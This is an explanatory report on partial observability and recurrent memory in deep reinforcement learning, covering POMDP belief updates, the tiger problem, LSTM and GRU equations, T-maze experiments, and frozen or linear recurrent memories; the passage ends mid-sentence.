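# Partial observability and recurrent memory in deep reinforcement learning

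## Why an agent that cannot see the whole state needs memory

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from reward how to act. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour so that later scores are higher. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to turn the agent's sensor readings into actions. Under partial observability, those readings contain only part of the information that matters for the next decision. A card player does not see the other hands, and a walking robot may have no sensor that measures how slippery the floor is. An agent that remembers what it saw and did earlier can often infer much of the missing information.

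An agent that cannot see the whole state needs memory to keep its earlier observations. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists the need for memory as one reason controllers for robots and virtual characters are hard to design by hand. A recurrent neural network can avoid this hand design. It carries a set of numbers from one step to the next, and training determines what they store.

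### States, rewards and the Markov property

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an environment whose full state the agent can see. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. At each step, the agent sees the state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to its next state.

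A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The same expected sum results without any discounting if the run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step, which is perhaps the more intuitive way to read γ.

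The Markov assumption is that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. An MDP with discounted rewards therefore always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so an agent that sees the whole state doesn't need memory.

An agent playing the video game Pong cannot see the whole state in a single frame. The state of an Atari 2600 game consists of the 128 bytes in the console's memory, but a player sees only the screen. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) points out that one frame of Pong shows the positions of the paddles and the ball but not the ball's velocity. If these positions are the same at two moments, but the ball is moving towards the agent's paddle at one and towards the opponent's at the other, the frames are identical. The right moves differ, so no rule that chooses an action from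 the current frame alone can get both right.

In Pong, a simple remedy is frame stacking, which gives the network a fixed number of recent observations at once, typically the last four frames. The network can then infer the ball's velocity from the change in its position between frames. Nothing is carried over from earlier inputs, so frame stacking works only when the missing information can be recovered from a short stretch of the recent past. A four-frame stack does not contain information that last appeared five frames ago.

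### Observations, and what the agent can infer from them

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) keeps the four parts of the MDP and adds a set of possible observations and an observation function O(o | s′). This function gives the probability that the agent's sensors deliver observation o when the environment has arrived in state s′. In the version of Kaelbling and colleagues, the probability may also depend on the action that led there. The agent still tries to maximise its expected return, but it chooses actions using observations, without access to the state. In Pong, the observation is the frame, and the ball's velocity is hidden state, the part of the environment's state that the agent cannot observe. Observations can also mislead. The running example in the same article is a robot in an office building that sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, or a T-junction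 for an L-junction, and whose wheels do not always carry it as far as intended.

A memoryless agent chooses its action from the current observation alone. If its rule is deterministic, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same, so in a building full of similar corridors it tends to get trapped in loops. Some randomness in its choices helps, because the agent can then act differently in places that look alike. But to do well it has to use its history, which is the full record of its observations and actions up to the present step.

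The history grows with every step, though, and most of it is irrelevant. What the agent needs is a summary, and for a POMDP theory supplies an ideal one. The belief b assigns to each state s the probability b(s) that the environment is in s, given the history. After the agent takes action a and receives observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right is the predicted probability of s′ before the new observation is taken into account. It multiplies the old belief in each state by the probability of moving from that state to s′, then adds the results. The factor O(o | s′) weights this prediction by the probability of observing o in state s′. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total over all states makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the action also affects the observation, O takes a as another argument.

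Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look exactly alike. The agent can try to move east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. At the start the agent is equally likely to be on any of the three ordinary squares. It moves east and does not see the goal. The prediction step gives the four squares the probabilities 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3; not seeing the goal rules out the third, and rescaling the rest gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent has received the same observation twice, but the probability that it is on the last square has risen from one in three to nearly three in four.

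Remembering only the most probable state may be simpler, and it is enough for some tasks, but it discards how sure the agent is. A lost agent should often act differently from one that knows where it is, for example by looking for a landmark. A single best guess with an error margin can also be inadequate. The office robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, and averaging those two places gives a location between them where it almost certainly is not.

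The full belief, by contrast, keeps everything from the history that the agent needs to choose its actions. Suppose two histories lead to the same belief. Under any plan, the probabilities of the next state, the next observation and every later reward are the same after both histories, because all of them can be computed from the belief and the model. The agent therefore has no reason to act differently after one history than after the other. Mathematicians call such a summary a sufficient statistic, and Kaelbling and colleagues cite Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) for this result. The belief can therefore replace the state. The sequence of beliefs has the Markov property, the reward for an action in a belief is the average Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), and an optimal policy for this fully visible process is optimal for the original POMDP.

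The argument holds only if the agent has a correct model of the environment, which matters a good deal in practice. Because the agent's reward is averaged over its belief, it can appear to earn reward just for being optimistic about where it is. Kaelbling and colleagues raise this worry and answer that the belief is computed from a correct model, so its probabilities are the true ones. If the model's transition or observation probabilities are wrong, their answer no longer holds, and the agent may act optimally for a situation it is not in.

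### The tiger problem

A standard teaching example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, makes the value of memory measurable. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It receives +10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, for a reward of −1, to learn which door the tiger is behind, but what it hears is correct only 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is again placed at random and the next round starts.

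At first the belief is even, and opening either door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. So the agent listens, and hears the tiger on the left. The belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

It should listen again. If the second sound also comes from the left, the belief becomes

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

and opening the right-hand door is now worth about +6.7. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the two cancel and the belief is back at 0.5. (With only one action left in the game, opening a door beats listening once the belief passes 0.9.)

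The agent's current observation, "tiger on the left", is the same after one sound from the left as after two. Opening the right-hand door loses 6.5 on average after one sound but gains 6.7 after two, and only an agent that remembers the first sound can tell these situations apart.

A memoryless agent has no good rule for opening a door. Suppose it opens the opposite door whenever it hears a sound. In this version of the problem, opening a door is also followed by a sound, which comes from a random side and carries no information. The agent cannot remember that it did not listen, so it opens again at even odds and keeps doing so, losing an average of 45 points each time. The best it can do is never open a door and lose 1 point per step. When the game goes on indefinitely, with discounting, the optimal policy is to listen until one side leads by two sounds and then open the other door. Using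 the numbers above, this takes an average of about 2.7 sounds per round and earns about 4 points per round after subtracting the listening penalties.

Frame stacking does not quite solve the tiger problem either. A stack of the last two sounds cannot distinguish "right, right", after which the agent should open the left-hand door, from "left, right, right", after which it should not, because the lead is only one and the belief is 0.85. A longer stack makes the mistake rarer, since long runs of alternating sounds are unlikely, but for any fixed length some sequence of sounds will still cause it. A running count of the lead, which never needs to go beyond two, avoids the mistake. The contents of a memory matter more than its length, since a few well-chosen numbers may replace a very long record.

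How much the agent must remember depends on how reliable its sensors are. When Kaelbling and colleagues lower the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the optimal policy is to listen until the agent has heard five more sounds from one side than the other, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.96. They also note that for some POMDPs no finite memory is enough, because the best behaviour requires counting without an upper limit.

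Listening changes only the agent's belief, not the tiger's location. A POMDP needs no special category for information-gathering actions like this, because their benefit comes from the better actions that a more certain belief allows later. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) proved the general form of this result. With a finite number of decisions left, the highest achievable expected reward is a convex, piecewise linear function of the belief. Convexity means that the expected reward for an uncertain belief is never higher than the average expected reward for the more certain beliefs that could replace it. The difference is the most reward the agent should give up to get the information.

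### Why exact beliefs are rarely available

The update formula requires T and O. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model and set aside the question of how to acquire one, but an agent that learns Pong from the screen starts with no such model. It does not know how the ball bounces, or even that there is a ball. The belief is also too large to store as a table with one probability for each possible setting of the console's 128 bytes. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such settings, a number with 309 digits, although the game visits only a tiny fraction of them.

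Even when the model is known and small, the agent still has to work out what to do in each belief, and a plan has to specify an action after every possible sequence of observations. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations. A four-step plan must name an action at 15 branching points, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, different plans. With a fifth step, there are more than 600 trillion. Good algorithms discard nearly all of these without evaluating them, but the general problem remains hard. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that the partially observable problem is PSPACE-complete, whereas the fully observable one was already known to be solvable in polynomial time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A fast general algorithm is even less likely for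 them than for NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether a round trip through many cities can be kept under a set length.

The problem is even harder over an unlimited horizon. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a policy of the required quality exists, with or without discounting. This result applies only to exact answers. Good approximations are still possible with discounting, because a plan for a long enough finite horizon comes arbitrarily close to the optimum.

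In 1998, the best exact method of Kaelbling and colleagues became impractical at about 15 states and 15 observations, but with approximation they found a very good solution to an 89-state corridor problem. Approximate planners have since handled problems with millions of states, but they typically start from a known model. The lack of such a model, more than the computation that planning requires, leads deep reinforcement learning towards a different kind of memory.

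### A recurrent network as a learned summary

The form of the belief update survives when the formula itself is out of reach. A new summary comes from the old summary, the last action and the new observation, and the rest of the history can go. A recurrent network has exactly this form. In its plainest version it computes

mₜ = tanh(W xₜ + R mₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the input at step t (the observation, often after some layers of processing, and sometimes the last action as well), mₜ₋₁ is the set of numbers kept from the step before, and the function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. The weights W and R and the offsets b stay the same at every step. Further layers turn mₜ into an action, or into an estimate of what each action is worth.

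Training does not specify what the numbers in mₜ should represent. It adjusts the weights to increase the return, and the agent earns less reward when its summary omits something it later needs. This guarantees much less than the belief does, because training does not push the network to keep facts that never affected reward. Whether the numbers end up resembling a belief has to be tested by experiment.

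The term "hidden state" has two meanings in this literature. In work on POMDPs, it means the part of the environment that the agent cannot observe, such as the velocity of the ball or which door the tiger is behind. In work on neural networks, it usually means the numbers inside a recurrent network. Hausknecht and Stone, who write about both subjects, use it in the second sense when they describe carrying forward or zeroing their network's "hidden state". In this report, "hidden state" always refers to the environment, and "memory vector" refers to the numbers that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next.

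*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) describes a conflict over weights in the plain network. If a unit is to store an input for a long time, the weight on its incoming connection has to let that input in and then keep later, irrelevant inputs out, and one fixed number cannot do both. The outgoing weight has a similar problem, because it must pass the stored value on when it is useful to the rest of the network and block it when it would interfere. The paper's solution, the LSTM (long short-term memory), adds gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, recomputed at every step, that multiplies whatever passes through it.

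The equations below are the standard ones from *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015), without the extra "peephole" connections that many implementations omit. The symbol ⊙ means element-wise multiplication, and the function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) keeps the gates between 0 and 1. Each line has its own weights.

The network first computes a candidate, the new content it might store:

zₜ = tanh(W_z xₜ + R_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)

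The input gate determines how much of the candidate gets in. Near 0, the cell ignores the present input altogether:

iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + R_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)

The forget gate determines how much of the old content stays:

fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + R_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

Together they update the cell c, where the LSTM keeps its long-lived content:

cₜ = iₜ ⊙ zₜ + fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁

The output gate, usually written o but here u because o already stands for an observation, controls what the rest of the network gets to see:

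uₜ = σ(W_u xₜ + R_u hₜ₋₁ + b_u)

hₜ = uₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The output gate allows an LSTM cell to hold information that is useless now but important later without letting it affect the present output, as *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) explains. The memory vector of an LSTM consists of c and h. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes c as the slow part and h as the fast part, because the network recomputes h completely at every step, while c keeps whatever share of its old value the forget gate lets through.

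An engineer could set the weights of a single cell by hand to solve the tiger problem, though training has to find an equivalent solution from rewards alone. The input would encode which side the last sound came from and whether the last action was listening. After a listening step, the candidate is close to +1 for a sound on the left and −1 for a sound on the right. The input and forget gates are both close to 1, so c holds the number of sounds heard on the left minus the number heard on the right. After a door has opened, both gates drop to 0, which discards the meaningless sound and clears the count for the next round. With the output gate fully open, h is about 0.76 when the left leads by one and 0.96 when it leads by two, so the layer above needs only a threshold between these values to choose between listening and opening.

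The original LSTM of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber could not have done the clearing so easily, because it had no forget gate and always kept the old content in full. Gers and colleagues later added the gate so that the cell could reset itself. Greff and colleagues compared the standard LSTM (with peepholes) with eight variants, each differing from it in one way, on speech recognition, handwriting recognition and polyphonic music modelling, in 5,400 runs that used about 15 years of processor time. None of the variants was significantly better than the standard design, and the forget gate and the tanh applied to the cell's output proved the most critical components. The study did not include reinforcement learning, where the data change as the agent's behaviour changes, so the ranking may not carry over exactly.

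Cho and colleagues proposed the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common and simpler relative of the LSTM. It merges the input and forget gates into a single update gate, so the network adds new content exactly to the extent that it discards old content. A reset gate controls how much of the old memory vector enters the candidate for the new one, and the GRU has no memory cell separate from its output. Greff and colleagues report that early comparisons with the LSTM gave mixed results.

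### How training reaches back in time

Neural networks learn by backpropagation. A training program measures the error at the output, works out how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct action, so the program has to calculate the error from the rewards. Hausknecht and Stone use Q-learning, in which the network predicts the return from each action. The error is the difference between this prediction and the sum of the reward the agent received and the discounted prediction for the next step.

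A recurrent network adds a complication, because the output at step 20 depends on the input at step 3 by way of every memory vector in between. Backpropagation through time deals with this by unrolling the network. The program treats 20 steps as one deep network of 20 layers that all share the same weights, runs it forward, and then passes the error back from the last layer to the first. For the cell of an LSTM the rule is

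δcₜ = δhₜ ⊙ uₜ ⊙ (1 − tanh²(cₜ)) + fₜ₊₁ ⊙ δcₜ₊₁

where δ marks how strongly the total error depends on the quantity that follows it. The first term is the effect that the cell has through its output at step t, which includes the effect of that output on the gates and the candidate one step later. The second term comes back from the future along the cell itself, multiplied by nothing except the forget gate. Since every step uses the same weights, the program adds up the contributions from all steps before it changes anything. In the tiger problem, this is how a loss at the door can alter the weights that governed what the cell stored at the first sound, several steps before. In a plain recurrent network the error tends to shrink or blow up exponentially on the way back.

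Unrolling a whole episode takes a lot of computer memory, because the program has to keep the activations of every step until the error has passed back through them, and an episode can run to thousands of steps. Most implementations therefore truncate the unrolling to a limited number of steps and pass no error further back than that. Hausknecht and Stone unroll ten steps, starting from random points in stored games with the memory vector set to zero.

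Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also truncated the gradient, but in a different way. In their original method, an error could travel back inside a cell for any number of steps, but stopped once it left through a gate or the cell's input. Training therefore took little computation, but the gradient was only approximate. Graves and Schmidhuber later trained LSTMs with full backpropagation through time. Greff and colleagues mention that programmers can check this exact gradient against small numerical changes in the weights, which makes mistakes in the code easier to catch.

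A network trained with the error cut off after ten steps can still remember things for longer when it runs, because its memory vector lasts for the whole episode. Hausknecht and Stone cite evidence from Karpathy, Johnson and Li that LSTMs can learn a function over short stretches and then apply it to longer sequences. Once a network has learned to count sounds, for example, it can do so at step 500 as well as at step 5. But the cutoff does limit what the network can learn. If an observation becomes useful only thirty steps later, no ten-step window contains both the observation and the reward that depends on it, so the error from that reward never reaches the step where the network should have stored the observation. The network may still learn to store it from occasions when the delay is short, if the task has any.

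## The T-maze, where a sign must be remembered down a corridor

In the T-maze, the agent starts at one end of a corridor, beside a sign that shows which way to turn at the junction at the other end. It can see the sign only from the start, so it must remember the sign for the whole corridor and has no shorter delays to learn from. Bakker (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, used this maze to test whether an LSTM trained by reward alone could remember a fact over a long delay.

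Each observation in Bakker's maze consists of three digits. At the start it is 011 or 110, depending on whether the goal lies north or south of the junction. Every corridor square gives 101, and the junction gives 010. The agent can move north, south, east or west. At the junction, a move towards the goal gives a reward of 4 and a move the other way gives −0.1, and either move ends the episode. The agent also receives −0.1 whenever it stands still.

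The junction looks the same wherever the goal is, so a memoryless agent can only guess there, for an average reward of (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95. An agent that remembers the sign gets 4. The sign determines the agent's belief about the goal at the first step, and nothing in the corridor changes it, so the agent needs only one bit of memory but has to keep it until the junction. With a corridor of 70 steps, frame stacking would have to feed the network 71 observations at once.

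### Bakker's experiment

Bakker varied the corridor's length from 5 to 70 steps and ran each of three methods ten times at each length. The first used an LSTM with three memory cells and 12 ordinary units. The second used a plain recurrent network of 16 units (an Elman network), trained with backpropagation through time. The third used a table of action values instead of a network, plus a single extra bit that the agent could switch on or off and then saw as part of its observation. Everything else in the learning system stayed the same.

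Reaching the junction is hard at first. An agent that picks its four moves at random needs about 2N(N + 1) steps on average to reach the end of a corridor of length N, which is nearly 10,000 steps for N = 70. By then the sign is far back in a long and erratic history. The agent has to learn to walk straight before it gets the shortest delay and episodes consistent enough to learn what the sign means.

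Bakker addressed this with directed exploration. A separate network learned to predict, from the current observation alone, how large the LSTM's prediction errors would be at that observation and soon after. The larger the predicted error, the more randomly the agent acted. In the corridor, the errors shrink once the agent has learned to go east, so the agent stops wandering. At the junction, the same turn can earn 4 in one episode and −0.1 in another, so the errors stay large and the agent keeps trying both directions until it has learned to use the sign.

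The learning rule also had to distinguish between actions whose values differed very little. Bakker discounted rewards by a factor of 0.98 per step, so a reward of 4 that is 70 steps away is worth only about 0.97. A step in the wrong direction delays the reward by two steps, which lowers that value by about 0.04. Errors in the network's estimates can easily hide such a small gap, so Bakker used Advantage learning, a variant of Q-learning that widens the gap between the best action and the others.

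A run counted as a success if the agent turned the right way in more than 80% of episodes while choosing some of its moves at random. Without the random moves, such agents in practice always turned correctly. The LSTM succeeded in all ten runs at every corridor length up to 50, and in gradually fewer runs beyond that. The plain network and the memory bit failed at much shorter lengths, and learned more slowly where they did succeed. The memory bit did worst, although the task requires exactly one bit of memory. Bakker suggests this is probably because the method never computes how a past setting of the bit affected the later reward, so it has to find the right setting largely by trial and error.

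In a noisy version of the maze, random numbers between 0 and 1 replaced the first and last digits of every corridor observation. The noise hardly affected either recurrent network, and the LSTM kept its lead. The memory bit performed much worse, because a table cannot generalise well across observations that are never quite the same.

The T-maze leaves out most of what makes control difficult, so Bakker added a harder test in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The agent saw the position of the cart and the angle of the pole, but not how fast either was changing. In half of the cases the controls were also reversed, so that "push left" pushed right. For the first second (50 steps), an input indicated which mode the agent was in, and then it went blank. The plain network never learned to balance the pole beyond those 50 steps. The LSTM learned to balance it indefinitely in both modes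 in two of ten runs, after an average of about 6.3 million training steps. In the other eight, it kept the pole up for hundreds or thousands of steps in both modes, so it had remembered the mode for a long time, but it usually controlled one mode better than the other. This result is much weaker than the one in the T-maze, and ten runs is a small sample.

### Why the error fades in a plain network

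The plain network fails because of how errors travel back through it. In its update, mₜ = tanh(W xₜ + R mₜ₋₁ + b), a small change in mₜ₋₁ changes mₜ by the factor

∂mₜ/∂mₜ₋₁ = Dₜ R

where Dₜ is a diagonal matrix that contains the slope of tanh for each unit, 1 − mₜ². By the chain rule, the effect of the memory vector at the sign on the memory vector at the junction is a product of one such factor for every step between them:

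∂m_N/∂m₀ = (D_N R)(D_N₋₁ R) … (D₁ R)

Backpropagation multiplies the error at the junction by this same product to work out how the network should have handled the sign.

With a single unit, the factors are ordinary numbers. If each is 0.9, then 70 steps leave 0.9⁷⁰ ≈ 0.0006 of the error, and training barely changes the weights that determine what the network stores at the sign. If each is 1.1, the error grows almost 800-fold and the weight updates become erratic. With many units, the same happens along different directions of the memory vector. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) shows that, for tanh-like functions whose slope never exceeds 1, the long-range error must vanish if the largest eigenvalue of R is below 1, and can explode only if it is above 1. An eigenvalue above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the slopes in Dₜ can still shrink the product.

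Choosing a larger weight does not solve the problem. With a recurrent weight of 2 and no further input, a single unit can store one bit quite reliably, because it settles near +0.9575 or −0.9575 and small disturbances die out. But tanh is nearly flat at those values, so each step of backpropagation multiplies the error by 2 × (1 − 0.9575²), or about 0.17. After ten steps, less than a ten-millionth of the error is left. The same small factor makes disturbances die out, so a plain unit that holds a bit reliably learns poorly which bit to hold.

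In an LSTM, the factor along the cell is the forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.99, then 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.5, so about half of the error gets back to the sign, nearly 800 times as much as with a factor of 0.9. About half of the stored value also remains when the agent reaches the junction. The input gate can close to limit how much noise in the corridor disturbs that value. The original LSTM had no forget gate, so the factor was exactly 1, and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that it could learn to bridge delays of more than 1,000 steps. Their tests did not involve an agent whose wandering changes the length of the delay.

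A gate near 1 preserves the error, which lets a network learn from further back. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) works out the same products for several gated networks and shows that the gates also alter the effective learning rate and the direction of the weight updates.

Wierstra, Förster and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent policy gradients*, put the practical limit of plain recurrent networks at about ten steps between related events. They too trained an LSTM on the T-maze, but with a different learning rule. Their network outputs the probability of each action, and the program changes its weights in the direction

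Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | Hₜ) · (Rₜ − B(Hₜ))

averaged over many episodes. Here π(aₜ | Hₜ) is the probability of the chosen action given the history Hₜ, Rₜ is the return from step t on, and B(Hₜ) is the return that a second LSTM predicted from the same history. Actions that led to more than the predicted return become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Backpropagation through time carries this signal from the turn at the junction back to the sign. Wierstra and colleagues report that the method outperformed earlier ones on three benchmarks, including the T-maze, so the advantage of the LSTM does not seem to depend on Bakker's particular learning rule.

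### Holding a fact and learning that it mattered

An agent can fail in the T-maze because it forgets the sign on the way, or because it doesn't learn which of its earlier steps led to the reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates these two difficulties by defining a length for each.

The memory length of a policy is the smallest number of recent observations, with the actions between them, that determines its next action as well as the full history does. The credit assignment length is the smallest number of steps over which the best action leads to a higher total reward than any worse action, measured at the point in the episode where this number is largest. Both lengths in Bakker's maze are estimated to equal the whole episode, because the agent must remember the sign until the end and a step east brings no reward until the agent reaches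 the goal.

Ni and colleagues therefore built two new mazes. In the passive T-maze, the agent reads the sign at the start, as in Bakker's, but receives a small penalty for every step it is behind schedule. A wrong step in the corridor is penalized immediately, so the credit assignment length is 1, while the memory length is still the whole episode. In the active T-maze, the sign is one square behind the start. The agent must first step away from the junction to read it, and that step earns no reward until the final turn, so both lengths are long again.

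They compared an LSTM with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps the recent observations and computes how much weight to give each one every time it acts, instead of compressing the past into a memory vector that it updates at every step. The error from the junction can therefore reach the sign directly, without passing through a long product of factors. This requires more computation, because the number of comparisons between observations grows with the square of the length of the history.

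In the passive maze, the transformer solved every length Ni and colleagues tried, from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM began to fail at 250, where it earned less than the 0.5 that a memoryless agent gets by guessing. In the active maze, both failed at 250. The transformer had already remembered the sign for that long in the passive maze, and its returns in the active maze showed that it reached the junction. Ni and colleagues conclude that the obstacle was credit assignment, since the agent never learned that the detour to the sign was worth making. At around 100 steps, the transformer also did better than the LSTM in the active maze, and adding layers helped up to about that length but not beyond.

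A more complicated test reduced the transformer's advantage. An agent saw a colour, spent a long time collecting apples, and then had to choose the door of the same colour. With long delays, both networks chose the right door only about a third of the time, no better than guessing, although the transformer collected far more apples. The transformer could represent the colour for that long, but a longer apple phase made the door choice a smaller share of the reward, so training did little to reinforce remembering the colour.

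The transformer may even be worse than the LSTM when a task needs only a short memory. In simulated robot tasks that hid either positions or velocities, the LSTM usually needed less experience to learn. All these results date from 2023 and used fairly small transformers trained with methods that learn action values, so they don't show how larger models or other training methods would perform.

### Recurrent networks with frozen weights

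A network may be able to hold a fact without any training of its memory, if holding the fact is separate from learning to use it. Wang, He and Jin (2026) tested this in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* by freezing the recurrent part of each network at random weights and training only the layers around it. The idea comes from reservoir computing, an older approach in which a fixed random network turns a sequence into a rich set of numbers and a trained output layer extracts the relevant information.

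They used two recurrent networks, the GRU and the linear recurrent unit. A linear recurrent unit updates its memory vector by

mₜ = Λ mₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

where Λ is a diagonal matrix of complex numbers. Each entry of the memory vector shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step and also rotates at a fixed rate. Nonlinear layers come before and after this update, but there are none inside it. An input from k steps ago contributes Λᵏ B x to the present memory vector, so an entry of Λ with magnitude 0.999 still keeps about 77% of it after 256 steps. Whether a random network remembers for long thus depends heavily on the range from which the program draws its initial values.

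The simplest test resembles the T-maze but involves no navigation. The agent sees one bit, then zeros for a fixed number of steps, and then has to report the bit. The other tests are 18 settings from POPGym (a collection of memory tasks for reinforcement learning), seven simulated movement tasks with either positions or velocities hidden, and four games in which the agent sees images.

| Test | Linear unit, trained | Linear unit, frozen | GRU, trained | GRU, frozen |
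|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest delay with perfect recall (steps) | 512 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| POPGym, mean return | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.435 | 0.386 |
| Movement tasks, mean return | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| Image games, mean return | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

On POPGym, the frozen GRU kept 88.7% of the trained GRU's return. The frozen agents trained only about 39% of their total weights with the linear unit and 30% with the GRU.

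Freezing the linear unit made little difference to its average score on POPGym, while a memoryless network scored about zero over the same 18 settings. The frozen unit's small lead shouldn't be taken as an advantage, because most of it comes from the medium version of a task in which the agent must keep recalling the first thing it saw. Neither unit did well there. The trained one scored −0.50 and the frozen one −0.18, with a wide spread between runs. Without that setting, the trained unit is ahead by about 0.01. Freezing also lowered some individual scores considerably. In the hardest version of a pole-balancing task, the GRU fell from 1.00 to 0.70.

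The trained layers around the memory contributed a lot to performance. Each frozen unit feeds a small trained layer, called a mixer, that recombines its outputs. When Wang and colleagues froze the mixers too, the return on POPGym fell from 0.464 to 0.392 for the linear unit and from 0.386 to 0.341 for the GRU. The layers before the memory also kept learning, including the part that processes images in the visual games. They could do so because errors can travel back through a recurrent unit even when its weights are frozen. Freezing therefore removes the problem of training the memory's weights, but the earlier layers still depend on errors that may fade on the way back.

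A single bit followed by zeros is about the easiest input to remember, because the zeros don't disturb it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Mochizuki-Freeman, Maini and Tiganj in which agents with frozen plain networks and frozen GRUs failed on three tasks that required counting or accumulating evidence. They may have failed because a memory that fades at a fixed rate doesn't separate how many events occurred from how long ago they occurred. If a unit loses half of its content in seven steps, one event now and two events seven steps ago leave the same trace. A trained gate can stay open and keep an accurate count, as in the tiger problem, but a random network needs several fading rates so that the output layers can reconstruct the count.

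Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run exhaustive ablations, that the computation required limited their benchmarks and comparisons, and that trained agents may not exactly meet the assumptions of their theoretical analysis. Their results make a frozen network a sensible baseline, and an experiment that claims a benefit from learned memory should show that it outperforms random memory.

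### When a linear memory is enough

The simplest fixed memory is a running average. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, studied a memory vector that moves a little towards each new observation:

zₜ = λ zₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) oₜ

Here λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and each possible observation has its own entry in the vector. If λ is rational, no two finite histories give the same trace, so the trace in principle determines the entire history. But histories that differ only in the distant past give almost the same trace, and a network has trouble learning to treat nearly identical inputs differently.

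The choice of λ therefore matters. For a T-maze of length k, Eberhard and colleagues use λ = (k − 1)/k. With k = 70, the sign still has a weight of about 0.005 in the trace at the junction, compared with about 4 × 10⁻²² if λ were 0.5. They prove that the set of functions a learner must search in the T-maze grows exponentially with the length of the corridor if the learner uses a window of recent observations, but only polynomially if it uses traces. With four possible observations, their measure of this set grows like 4ᵏ for windows and no faster than k³ for traces. Traces have this advantage only when λ is at least one half; below that, they are equivalent to windows in the theory.

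A neural network does not have to learn a separate value for every possible window, so the exponential growth need not appear in practice. Eberhard and colleagues still found an advantage for traces when they trained agents in a T-maze, with 50 runs per setting. Each agent received either a stack of observations as long as the corridor or two traces, one containing just the current observation and the other fading slowly. The traces did better in long corridors, where the stacked input made the network very large and hard to train. To choose λ, though, the designer had to know the corridor's length.

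A running average suits a single sign, but it is less obvious that a linear memory could stand in for a belief, because the belief update is not linear. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, found conditions under which it can. The argument starts from the update b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s). Suppose each state leads to exactly one next state, and no two states lead to the same one. The sum then has only one term that is not zero, and taking logarithms gives

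log b′(s′) = log O(o | s′) + log b(s) + constant

where s is the one state that leads to s′. The new log-belief is the old one with its entries rearranged, plus a term that depends only on the new observation. Rearranging entries and adding are both linear operations. A final nonlinear layer can turn the result back into probabilities, and the constant disappears when they are rescaled to add up to 1. The memory vector needs only one number for each state.

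The goal in the T-maze meets this condition because it stays in place for the whole episode. The tiger also meets it while the agent is listening. Each sound shifts the difference between the two log-beliefs up or down by log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73, so a running count of sounds tracks the difference exactly. When several states can lead to the same next state, the sum generally keeps more than one term, and its logarithm can't be split into a sum of logarithms. Zhao and colleagues extend the exact result to action-free environments where some states merge, provided that the input layer also receives the last few observations.

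Most environments are not fully predictable, so Zhao and colleagues also allow a small probability, of order ε, that the state departs from its usual course. Old evidence can then become wrong, and the memory has to forget. Their filter keeps a share 1 − δ of the old vector, rearranged as before, and gives the new evidence a weight of δ:

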